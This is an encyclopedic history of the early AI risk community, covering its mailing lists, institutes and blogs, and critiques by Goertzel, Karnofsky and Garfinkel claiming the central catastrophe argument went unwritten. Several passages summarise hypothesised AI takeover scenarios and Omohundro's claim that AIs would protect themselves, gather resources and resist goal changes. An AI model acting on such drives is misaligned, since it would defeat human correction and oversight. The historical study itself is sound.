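# Unpublished strategic reasoning and oral tradition in the early AI risk communities

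## The early AI risk groups and how they exchanged ideas

The AI risk community is the loose network of people who, from the 1990s on, worried that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. They worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. For most of its first two decades the community was small and had little standing in universities, and its members did much of their thinking on email lists, on blogs, at workshops and over lunch. Some of the arguments they worked out this way later appeared in bestselling books and reached the British parliament and the founders of large AI companies. People still disagree about how much of that thinking an outsider could have read at the time, and about whether the gaps in the public record did any harm.

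An oral tradition is a set of beliefs and arguments that people pass on mainly by talking, with no text that an outsider could read and check. The term fits the AI risk community only loosely, because much of its discussion took place in writing. But an outsider can't read or check an email sent only to a few dozen acquaintances either.

### The mailing lists

Many of these discussions began on the Extropians list, an email list that the Extropy Institute founded in 1991. The institute's members were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind, and they argued about cryonics, nanotechnology, politics and AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, traced the history of the main ideas in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012). He wrote that important new ideas came up in hundreds of discussions on the list. The philosopher Nick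 Bostrom, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel developed some of these ideas in public writing years later.

In the early years outsiders could not read any of this. According to *META* (1998), a notice to subscribers, the list was for "a significant period" open only to members of the institute and others who paid, and most subscribers already knew each other. The fee was dropped in about 1995, and strangers joined. By May 1998 the institute's Max More was ready to divide the list. In another notice headed *META*, More (1998) announced an open list, where people could go on debating "the basics", and a members-only list, Extropians-Select, for in-depth discussion and strategy.

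Yudkowsky did something similar a year later. In April 1999, aged nineteen, he announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about, as fast as possible, the technological singularity (the point at which machines smarter than humans start to drive progress, after which the future becomes very hard to predict). Under the long charter in his announcement, *LIST* (1999), he would approve each subscriber himself, looking for "time, brains, influence, or money". He expected to be lenient with millionaires because the movement had more brains than money. Members were to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential and not even discuss its ideas with friends. He sent general debate about the singularity back to the Extropians list, but members could argue at length on the new list about any topic too sensitive for public discussion. His standing disclaimer,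 "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know," appeared at the foot of the email.

The launch was due on 11 April. Some chronologies, including the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, give 11 March, probably because Yudkowsky wrote "Sunday, March 11th" in the charter. The 11th fell on a Sunday in April that year, not in March.

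SL4, which Yudkowsky also started, carried its first email on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". One early member recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already knew, and that the list split off from the Extropians to discuss the most shocking material, above all AGI. The list had a moderator, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said it usually favoured advanced topics over going through the basics again. This improved conversation among people who had been there from the start, but members had fewer and fewer occasions to explain the basics to anyone else.

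### Institutes, blogs, funders and companies

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky came to think between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and over the following years the institute's emphasis shifted from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one.

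Much of the urgency came from the idea of a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual mechanism is self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research redesigns itself and each new version is better at redesigning than the last. If that happens in days, people may have no chance to notice and correct a mistake in the AI's goals. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff therefore has to do most of the safety work beforehand, by reasoning about machines that do not exist yet.

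Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 with Bostrom as director and money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. It grew partly out of the same list. Bostrom and one of his first hires, Anders Sandberg, had both been Extropians, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI produced 40 journal papers in about its first twenty months, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). But the early papers were mostly about topics other than AI risk, especially human enhancement, because a group with three salaried researchers besides the director had to write what academic funders would recognise. Sandberg writes that members had discussed existential risk from AI for many years before it became a core part of their academic research, around 2010.

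The discussion moved onto the open web in November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson and FHI started Overcoming Bias, at first a group blog about rationality and the future. Yudkowsky wrote extensively for it, and in February 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a discussion site that anyone could read and join. In March 2010, Wei Dai, a veteran of both the Extropians list and SL4, invited the members of another email list to LessWrong. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) warned them that new members were expected to have a good grasp of the site's ideas about rationality before posting, and especially before arguing. He pointed them to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays.

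Outside funders had different habits. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began talking to the Singularity Institute in February 2011, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky posted the conversation to GiveWell's mailing list two months later. He also posted his correspondence from that summer with Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was on the first phone call. In May 2012 Karnofsky published on LessWrong his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The next year it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

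The first companies that set out to build AGI were part of the same small community. Goertzel ran one of them, Novamente, and for a time also held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute joined Novamente in funding OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Demis Hassabis presented at an FHI conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was new. OpenAI followed in 2015, backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021.

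### What these people were reasoning about

Some of the talk was technical or philosophical. Most of the later trouble came from strategic reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do: how fast AI would arrive, who should build it, what to publish and which projects to fund.

An early example is an exchange on the Extropians list in September 1998. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the singularity, argued that the speed-up would look nearly vertical to humans, because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson and More objected to his claims about timing. The programmer Hal Finney strengthened Vinge's point, arguing that a machine's simulations could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind can model (Finney 1998). Although the exchange settled no question of fact, the shape of the speed-up matters for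 strategy, because people who expect a vertical rise will want to spend their money and effort quite differently from people who expect a slope.

The question of who should build AGI is hard to separate from the question of what to publish about it. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, described a belief common around the institute that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely end the human race. He pointed out that anyone who accepts this belief should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish papers on how to build AGI. Goertzel rejected it and wanted to build early systems, study them and learn from them in the open. MIRI, by contrast, announced in 2018 that it would keep its research results internal by default. Karnofsky's 2012 post on funding is ordinary strategic reasoning, a funder explaining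 a refusal, and is notable mainly because he published it.

### Degrees of being unwritten

"Unwritten" can mean several different things, and people who argue about the early AI risk community often have different ones in mind. Six degrees are worth keeping apart:

- Never put into words. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot easily put, into words. A former member of FHI told Sandberg that there was "no cookie-cutter template" for replicating the institute, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. An administrator who copied the organisational structure would get a cargo cult.
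- Spoken only. Most meetings at FHI were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally, and staff worked things out at the whiteboards that Sandberg calls the institute's "shared brains". His report includes a photograph of one board covered in notes on self-reflexive AI. The photograph preserves the notes, but the argument that went with them was in the room.
- Written for a closed circle. The posts on the 1999 Singularitarian list are the plainest case, since the members had to treat them as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them public.
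- Public but scattered. In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff on Overcoming Bias. Anyone could read the posts, but a reader had to follow two months of them to get the whole dispute. MIRI brought them together as an ebook in September 2013.
- Public and later lost. Most of the web links in the surviving Extropians messages no longer work, according to the programmer who built *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. A reader can find a post praising or attacking some essay and then, unless the Internet Archive happened to save a copy, have no way to see the essay.
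- Public and systematic. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the case for AI risk at length, in order, for readers who have never met its author.

The same argument can be more accessible to some people than to others. Bostrom began in 2009 with a single chapter on AI for a book about existential risk. The chapter outgrew the book, a study group at FHI discussed it as it developed, and in January 2011 an early manuscript circulated among attendees of the conference where Hassabis spoke. For the next three years, a few dozen well-placed people could have read a fairly systematic text, while a computer scientist who had missed the conference had only papers and blog posts. They could therefore have given different but truthful accounts of what was in writing in 2012.

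### Four positions

The disagreement over this history comes down to four positions:

- The people who believed the central argument for AI catastrophe never properly wrote it down.
- The argument was public all along, and the critics who could not find it had not done the reading.
- A new field has to think by talking, because its terms and questions are not yet settled enough for careful papers.
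- Some of the reasoning would have done harm in public, and the people who held it back were right to do so.

Goertzel gave the clearest early statement of the charge that nobody had written the argument down. In 2010 he reported that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had still not seen a clear logical argument, so he assembled one himself from what he had heard and read. Defenders of the public record have to say where a complete version was. If it was scattered in pieces across several places, the dispute becomes whether the believers or the critic should have put them together.

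People who defend conversation and people who defend secrecy can both accept that much of the reasoning went unwritten, but their explanations lead to different predictions. Ideas that were only discussed aloud until their terms settled should appear in writing after some years, which can be checked. Reasoning withheld as dangerous should stay unpublished, so it is much harder to distinguish from reasoning that was never very good. The defence of secrecy therefore raises the question of who gets to decide that an argument is too dangerous to publish when people outside the circle cannot see it, which the defence of conversation mostly does not.

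## The charge that the central argument had not been written down

The people who complained most carefully that nobody had written the argument down already had ties to the Singularity Institute. Ben Goertzel had spoken at its conferences and argued with several of its leaders over the years. His title of Director of Research was nominal, since by his own account the only research he directed there was OpenCog. But he knew the staff well and was still an advisor in October 2010, when he published his complaint about what he called their "Scary Idea".

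In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He rejected the Scary Idea itself, the stronger claim that this is *highly likely* unless the design is provably safe. He also complained that people rarely explained "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, and somebody has to decide which are reasonable. He asked anyone who knew of a written argument to send him a link, and promised to revise his essay if he turned out to be wrong.

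He had a personal reason to want a written argument. In the essay, which the emerging-technology think tank IEET also carried, he recounted that readers influenced by the institute had swamped the comments under a post about his AGI project, OpenCog. Some hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being sure of safety to committing the Holocaust.

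### Building the argument in order to reject it

The argument that Goertzel put together for the Scary Idea has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
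4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

So if someone builds an advanced AGI without such a design, it probably goes through a hard takeoff, and the result is probably one of the many kinds of mind that would not keep people around. Goertzel thought this argument made sense if you accepted its premises, but he didn't accept most of them.

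He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence tends to bring some empathy with it. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong view on the last premise, because he thought the odds would depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

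These replies are about as informal as the premises. But Goertzel claimed only that he had seen no careful argument for the last three premises, and that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He was not trying to show that AGI would be safe.

In an online comment, he described how his conversations with people from the institute almost always went. They would tell him that a human-level AGI built with OpenCog, without a provably Friendly design, would almost surely kill everyone. When he asked why, they would say that the argument was very complex but that he should understand it if he read LessWrong. He would reply that he had read the posts, and ask whether anyone had presented the argument formally and systematically. They would say no, it was really complex, and nobody who understood it had had time to spell it out like that.

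Goertzel wrote both parts of this conversation, so it's fair to suspect some caricature. But the institute's own director, Luke Muehlhauser, took much the same view. Muehlhauser had joined the staff in September 2011, and he and Goertzel debated in writing early the next year. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), published on LessWrong, Goertzel said that a long-time staff member, Michael Anissimov, had promised after the 2010 essay to write him a systematic, rigorous argument. Neither Anissimov nor anyone else had written one. Goertzel wanted the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was a common intuition with no rigorous argument behind it.

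Muehlhauser answered, "I have the same complaint." He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the singularity ten years earlier, and thought they could have. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up clear arguments for whatever he ended up believing after formalising them.

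Muehlhauser's concession is better evidence for the charge than anything Goertzel could say himself, because Muehlhauser had every reason to point to a text if he knew of a good one. But he was conceding only the lack of a "formal" argument, by which he and Goertzel meant one in the manner of analytic philosophy, with the premises stated and defended in order. An argument can be much less formal than that and still be written down.

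### Arguments too vague to rebut

Holden Karnofsky came to the question as a funder, because people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In his post of May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he linked to the most concise summary of the institute's views that he knew of, and then gave his own impression of what it believed. His version runs in six steps:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
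2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score it can.
3. It will be so much more powerful than people that it can reshape the world to suit that function, and they will be unable to stop it.
4. So it is crucial that the function fit reasonably well with what humans want. If it doesn't, the AGI will essentially wipe out humanity.
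5. Unless its makers take great care, it won't fit, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
6. So it is crucial to develop a theory of "Friendliness", which its developer could use to build a safe AGI or pass on to others who are building one.

Karnofsky had thought from the start that this skipped important steps. For a long time he blamed his own poor understanding, and he stopped doing so only after many discussions with supporters and others he believed knew the subject. He raised three main objections. First, he argued that an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous, however carefully experts had checked it, and he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Second, he said the institute ignored the possibility of AGI that works as a tool and doesn't act on its own. Third, he said the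 institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI, which nobody seemed to have argued for in public.

He said openly that these objections were not a tight case against the institute, and that its arguments were too vague for anyone to make one. Each objection had many possible answers, but neither the institute's public arguments nor its private ones showed which answer it would defend. For example, a defender could answer the objection about a carefully checked Friendly AGI by saying that a good enough proof removes the need for experiments, or by accepting the bad odds and saying that every alternative is worse. A critic who rebuts the first answer has not addressed the second, and might find that the institute never held either.

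Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's comment on a draft at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence as an organisation, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He said he was working on both kinds. His comment left open whether the institute was right about AI, because he did not say which of the objections to its argument were correct. But he accepted that the institute had not clearly written down its answers to the objections he considered incorrect.

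Karnofsky also treated the missing argument as evidence about the institute's general competence. The institute had made raising awareness of the risk one of its main goals and had published an enormous amount of argument, a very large proportion of which he had examined. If it still hadn't made a clear and compelling case, he thought, that counted against it. Goertzel went further and suspected that staff would find huge holes in the argument if they tried to write it out rigorously, and that they had perhaps avoided trying because they already sensed this.

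Karnofsky's inference is the safer one. An organisation can fail to write something down for mundane reasons, and Muehlhauser said he was busy being executive director. That accounts for a few months of delay in 2012, but it does less to explain the ten years before, when by Muehlhauser's own account Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have written the paper. The institute seems to have had other priorities in those years.

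### The two versions compared

Both critics had talked at length with the same organisation's supporters, and they tried to state its case less than two years apart, but they presented noticeably different arguments.

| Point in the argument | Goertzel's version | Karnofsky's version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AGI is coming | Not a premise | Some chance within 20 to 100 years |
| How the AGI works | One of a vast range of possible minds | Probably maximises a utility function |
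| How it gets out of control | Hard takeoff, fairly likely past a certain level | Superior intelligence makes it too powerful to stop, with nothing about speed |
| Why its goals would be bad | Few possible minds are friendly to humans | Human values are a tiny subset of what is possible |
| Why good intentions aren't enough | Roughly human values drift, because value is fragile | Without great care the utility function will be "Unfriendly" |
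| What would prevent disaster | A provably Friendly design | A theory of Friendliness, for the institute or others to use |

Some of these differences arise because the two men were asking different questions. Goertzel wanted to know why anyone thought his project would kill everybody, and could therefore assume that somebody might build AGI. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute's work deserved money, so his version had to begin with a date for AGI and end with a role for the institute. The differences over hard takeoff and utility functions are harder to explain this way, because they concern what the danger is.

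If Goertzel is right that progress toward superhuman AI will be gradual, his third premise is doubtful. Karnofsky's six steps, as written, are unaffected, because they require only that an AGI ends up far more powerful than people, which could take thirty years. If Karnofsky is right to question whether an AGI must have a utility function, his second step fails, and the rest of his list depends on it. Goertzel's version doesn't mention utility functions. Its first premise needs only a mind that is indifferent to people, and a mind could be indifferent without having a utility function. A supporter could therefore honestly answer either critic by switching to the other's version, because no text established which version was the real one.

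Each man knew of the other's premise. Karnofsky's summary leaves out a sudden jump, but his third objection is that the institute's work depends on one. He had made a similar point a year earlier, in a phone call with the donor Jaan Tallinn on 10 May 2011. In the transcript, which opens Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said that someone who wants the institute's work to matter must believe in a hard takeoff and also that it will take one specific form, a computer rewriting its own source code. He was treating hard takeoff as a premise that the institute needed and had not defended.

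Goertzel questioned the other premise in a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser. He doubted that anyone could build a highly intelligent system driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing explicit goals takes so much more computation than other kinds of intelligent process. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none for the opposite view. Karnofsky had tried to find such an argument. Supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on why an AGI would probably have certain goals, but he found that it defined artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts on them, so the definition already included the premise he was questioning.

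The versions agree most closely about values. In both, few of the possible minds or utility functions would suit humans. Goertzel's reply applies to both versions. He told Anna Salamon of the institute that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it with care, so the share of all possible minds that are friendly is little evidence about the one they would get. The objection is good but not decisive, because a supporter can still say that goals that look friendly would fail to suit humans. This is the fragility premise, which Goertzel also said nobody had argued for carefully.

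### A proof with missing steps

By 2020, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out the argument at length, had been out for six years. But Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, complained that the arguments written out most fully were ones that many people had since moved away from, and that hardly anyone had written out the newer ones. He said this in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview published that July by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact.

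Garfinkel used "classic" for a group of arguments that people had mostly worked out in the mid-2000s, and that readers knew from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. He had found them convincing at first, but now thought that they relied too much on a single system making a massive jump in ability, and that they separated what an AI can do from what it is trying to do more sharply than AI research justifies. He also made a more general version of Goertzel's point about random minds. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he said, but it would be a mistake to predict from this that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. A sound prediction also requires looking at the process that produces the design, and asking whether it favours harmless results.

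Some of the newer arguments did not depend on a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly continuous progress and still saw a risk of catastrophe. Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some of this work, but said much of it consisted of "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". In one of them, he recounted, Christiano briefly described how AI might go wrong. Robin Hanson replied that this was a familiar problem in economics, where someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own, and that nothing in the research on that problem suggests a cleverer agent makes things worse. Christiano answered him, and the exchange mostly ended there. Garfinkel wanted somebody to go through the economics literature and find out who was right. People were moving millions of dollars and changing careers because of these arguments, and he thought everyone would be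 worried if the case for taking climate change seriously rested on a few blog posts, some conversations among generalists and "one book that a lot of people have sort of moved away from".

It is hard to establish how far people had moved away, since much of the movement also happened in conversation. Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, said that average views had shifted over the previous three years, and that people had become less confident in sudden progress and in AGI arriving very soon. One commenter there remembered it differently. In the summer of 2017 he had already heard a lot of talk, some of it from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk. Christiano's public post against a fast takeoff did not come out until February 2018. The commenter also thought few individuals had changed their minds, and that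 younger people with different views had joined. If he's right, anyone who relied on published work in late 2017 was studying an argument that some insiders already regarded as out of date.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that people on LessWrong, including himself, had noticed many problems with the classic arguments and had written about them there. Garfinkel agreed, and said that Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had published good critiques long before. He could not clearly explain why these had so little influence, but felt that "something went wrong, epistemically".

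In the interview, Garfinkel compared his position to that of someone reading a published proof. The reader notices an assumption that looks wrong and a place where the conclusion doesn't clearly follow. Perhaps the author knew the missing steps, but the reader can't fill them in. These problems don't show that the theorem is false, because someone may be able to drop the bad assumption, replace it with a better one or supply the steps. The reader can conclude only that nobody has yet given a tight argument for the theorem.

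A possible catastrophe deserves a serious investigation even when the argument for it has holes. This is the right reply to anyone who takes Goertzel's or Karnofsky's complaint as a reason to think AI is safe. Garfinkel reasoned the same way when his estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI dropped by roughly a factor of ten and he still wanted the field to grow.

The reply gives less support to what believers asked of others. Goertzel's commenters wanted him to abandon his project, the institute's supporters wanted donors to choose it over other charities, and Garfinkel worried that his own community was telling people to leave other good work for AI. Justifying any of these requests requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which an argument with missing steps doesn't provide. Garfinkel said he would be uncomfortable encouraging someone leaning towards work on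 biological risks to switch to AI based on the arguments as they stood.

### What it cost the critics

When an argument is unwritten, its critics have no fixed version to hold its supporters to. Goertzel's example was a guest lecture that Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. He asked for an argument and she gave the one about random minds. When he answered that, she said he must at least admit that the risk wasn't zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. That is a far weaker claim than near-certain extinction, and almost nobody would dispute that the risk is above zero. Goertzel said he had had pretty much the same argument with Yudkowsky and at least four others from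 the institute's circle. He was paraphrasing from memory, and Muehlhauser sympathised only on the condition that he remembered correctly. But Goertzel had a similar complaint about a paper that Muehlhauser and Salamon had just written. They wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, which he found nearly obvious and much milder than what people from the institute told him in person.

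Definitions also shifted when both sides were trying to understand each other. In the correspondence with Tallinn, Karnofsky's notes of their call defined a hard takeoff as one that gives humans no time to react. In his edited transcript, Tallinn instead called hard takeoffs dangerous because people can't correct or reverse them. He thought this was more precise, and when Karnofsky asked about the change, he offered a wording that combined the two. The difference matters because a slow change can also be irreversible. Karnofsky's own terms caused just as much trouble. He and Tallinn discussed his imagined AGI, which would only make predictions and report them, for about a month before they agreed on whether it counted as a full AGI. On the call, Dario Amodei had told Tallinn that he found the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the concepts most likely wouldn't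 apply at all to what actually happened.

Objections were also easy to dismiss. Supporters had told Karnofsky that his were "layman's misunderstandings", a charge that is hard to answer when there is no agreed text. In the LessWrong thread about *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a reader who said he was a donor to the institute asked it to list its main premises, with references and probability estimates. Another member suspected that the donor would only make new demands if the institute met these, and said that supporters could rationally believe in the Scary Idea without making him understand it. People can have good reasons that they haven't explained, but this gave the donor no way to tell good reasons from bad ones. The member conceded that more documentation would be desirable.

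Critics also had to work out the argument before they could answer it. Goertzel had to construct the case against his own project in the time left over from building AGI and from the commercial AI work that paid his mortgage. He pointed out that the institute, unlike him, paid people to write and philosophise full-time. Karnofsky and Tallinn exchanged long emails for six weeks. Early on, Karnofsky remarked that they were learning more about each other's views by email than they had by phone, but people from the institute had repeatedly made one of Tallinn's arguments to him, never in a way that made sense to him. At the end, Tallinn suggested that a natural next step would be to list the arguments for and against each part of Karnofsky's scenario, which is where a critic of a published argument can start.

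Some people who might have criticized the argument never started. Garfinkel thought that people who found a gap in it often assumed that someone better informed had already filled it, perhaps in a private Google document they hadn't seen. Goertzel had a similar experience in 2012, when people associated with the institute often hinted at great unpublished discoveries about Friendly AI. He somewhat doubted that these existed, but he couldn't rule them out. Lempel and colleagues record that Garfinkel also suspected a feedback loop in which people saw that many others accepted the arguments and concluded that somebody must have checked them thoroughly.

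## The reply that the argument was public and went unread

Defenders of the early community can point to a lot of public writing. By the spring of 2012 an outsider could have read a book-length work on Friendly AI, a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, a long public debate about hard takeoff and several years of essays on LessWrong. If these texts contained the argument, then Goertzel and Karnofsky, who complained that nobody had properly written it down, were objecting to its format. In that case, other critics may not have read the texts.

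### What an outsider could have read by early 2012

The best evidence for this defence is a list that Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong in April 2012, a month before Karnofsky published his criticism. Muehlhauser's *AI risk bibliography (draft)* (2012) has 82 entries, from an 1863 newspaper article by Samuel Butler to papers still in press, and 67 of them date from 2011 or earlier. Apart from some of the oldest items, Muehlhauser generally included only sources that analysed AI risk at length. These are the main texts that supporters of the institute could cite, including blog writing that he left off the list:

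- *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) runs to nearly 280 pages, 46 of them glossary. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that AI might pass the human level very quickly, so no safety measure should depend on the AI staying dim or believing something false. He also warned against expecting AIs to have evolved human motives such as selfishness. Most of the work is about how to design an AI's goals.
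- *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004), a web document by Yudkowsky, proposes that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It takes the danger largely as given.
- Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) fills ten pages of a conference volume. Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from changing, because these things help with almost any goal.
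- Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) is a 38-page chapter in the Oxford collection, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky argued that possible minds vary enormously, that an AI's intelligence might jump suddenly, and that people therefore have to solve the problem of its goals in advance. It is probably the nearest thing to a single public statement of the case from those years.
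- The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate began on 12 November 2008. The 2008 posts take up more than 400 pages of the later book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).
- The essays on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky wrote mostly from 2006 to 2009, include many on why an AI's goals would go wrong.

Some of the essays do defend premises that Goertzel thought nobody had argued for carefully. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an AI learning human values from examples could fit all of them and still learn something else. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smiling face" sorts every possible picture into those that fit and those that don't, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half the remaining concepts, and a learner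 with no built-in preferences would need to see every possible picture to be sure of the right one. Real learners generalise from far fewer examples, so what they learn depends mostly on their built-in preferences.

This is a good argument that examples alone don't settle what an AI will value. It doesn't show that an AI with roughly human preferences built in would get human values wrong, and Goertzel was planning a roughly human-like design.

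The bibliography's 67 older entries show that people had been writing about the subject for a long time, but many of them don't make the institute's case. Goertzel himself has seven entries in the bibliography, counting joint work, against Yudkowsky's five. One paper on the list argues that "Friendly AI" won't work, and another that the singularity is inevitably good. The list also omits the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the LessWrong essays, which supporters kept recommending to Goertzel.

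An idea can also be public for a long time without anyone defending it. In a timeline of such ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the fragility of human values back to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. Its machines have orders to protect people from harm, so they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The story makes the worry easy to grasp, but gives no reason to think real machines would behave this way.

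Both of the main critics had done the reading. Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years" in an endorsement that appears at the front of the work. Karnofsky had read the vast majority of the Sequences and enjoyed them.

The charge fits some other people better. Four days into the 2008 debate, Hanson described a winning competitor's "friendliness" in a sense that had little to do with Yudkowsky's technical term. Yudkowsky replied that if Hanson thought this was what he meant by Friendly AI, it showed "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record. By then, Hanson had been sharing a blog with Yudkowsky, and *Creating Friendly AI* had been online for seven years.

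### The argument in four sentences

One LessWrong commenter found it strange that people called the argument for Goertzel's "Scary Idea" unwritten, since it seemed simple and direct. The commenter's version has four steps. A hard takeoff gives an AI overwhelming power very quickly. During the takeoff, its goals become permanently fixed. Unless those goals include everything that matters to humans and are right in every other respect, the outcome is horrible. An AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values unless someone programs them in precisely. The commenter thought that only the claim about hard takeoff was really speculative.

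This version is short enough to quote and test, unlike what Karnofsky and Goertzel had been given. But it is a third version of the argument. Neither critic's summary included the premise that an AI's goals become fixed, and Goertzel's emphasized almost the opposite, roughly human values drifting into something worse. The two ideas are compatible if the drift happens before the goals are fixed, but a reader would have to work that out.

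Another commenter replied that the arguments for goals becoming fixed were questionable, and that the steps about human values had no impressive technical support anywhere. The first commenter agreed that those steps were hard to support technically because they involve so many non-technical concepts. By then they were disputing the support for each step, which Goertzel had originally asked for.

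Each step of the argument did have some support in public texts, and the defenders' case is strongest when the steps are compared with those texts.

| Step | Where a reader could find support | What a sceptic could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| A hard takeoff gives an AI overwhelming power | The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | Why would one AI improve so much faster than everyone else? |
| Its goals become fixed | Omohundro's 2008 paper | Why assume that it has explicit goals? |
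| Goals that are slightly wrong lead to disaster | Yudkowsky's essays on value | How wrong do they have to be? |
| It won't arrive at human values by itself | *Magical Categories* | Would a human-like design do better? |

The sceptic's question about hard takeoff is the hardest to answer from the texts. In the debate, Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team building computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, but it never came close to taking over anything and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability or structure. He thought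 this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart's team had not.

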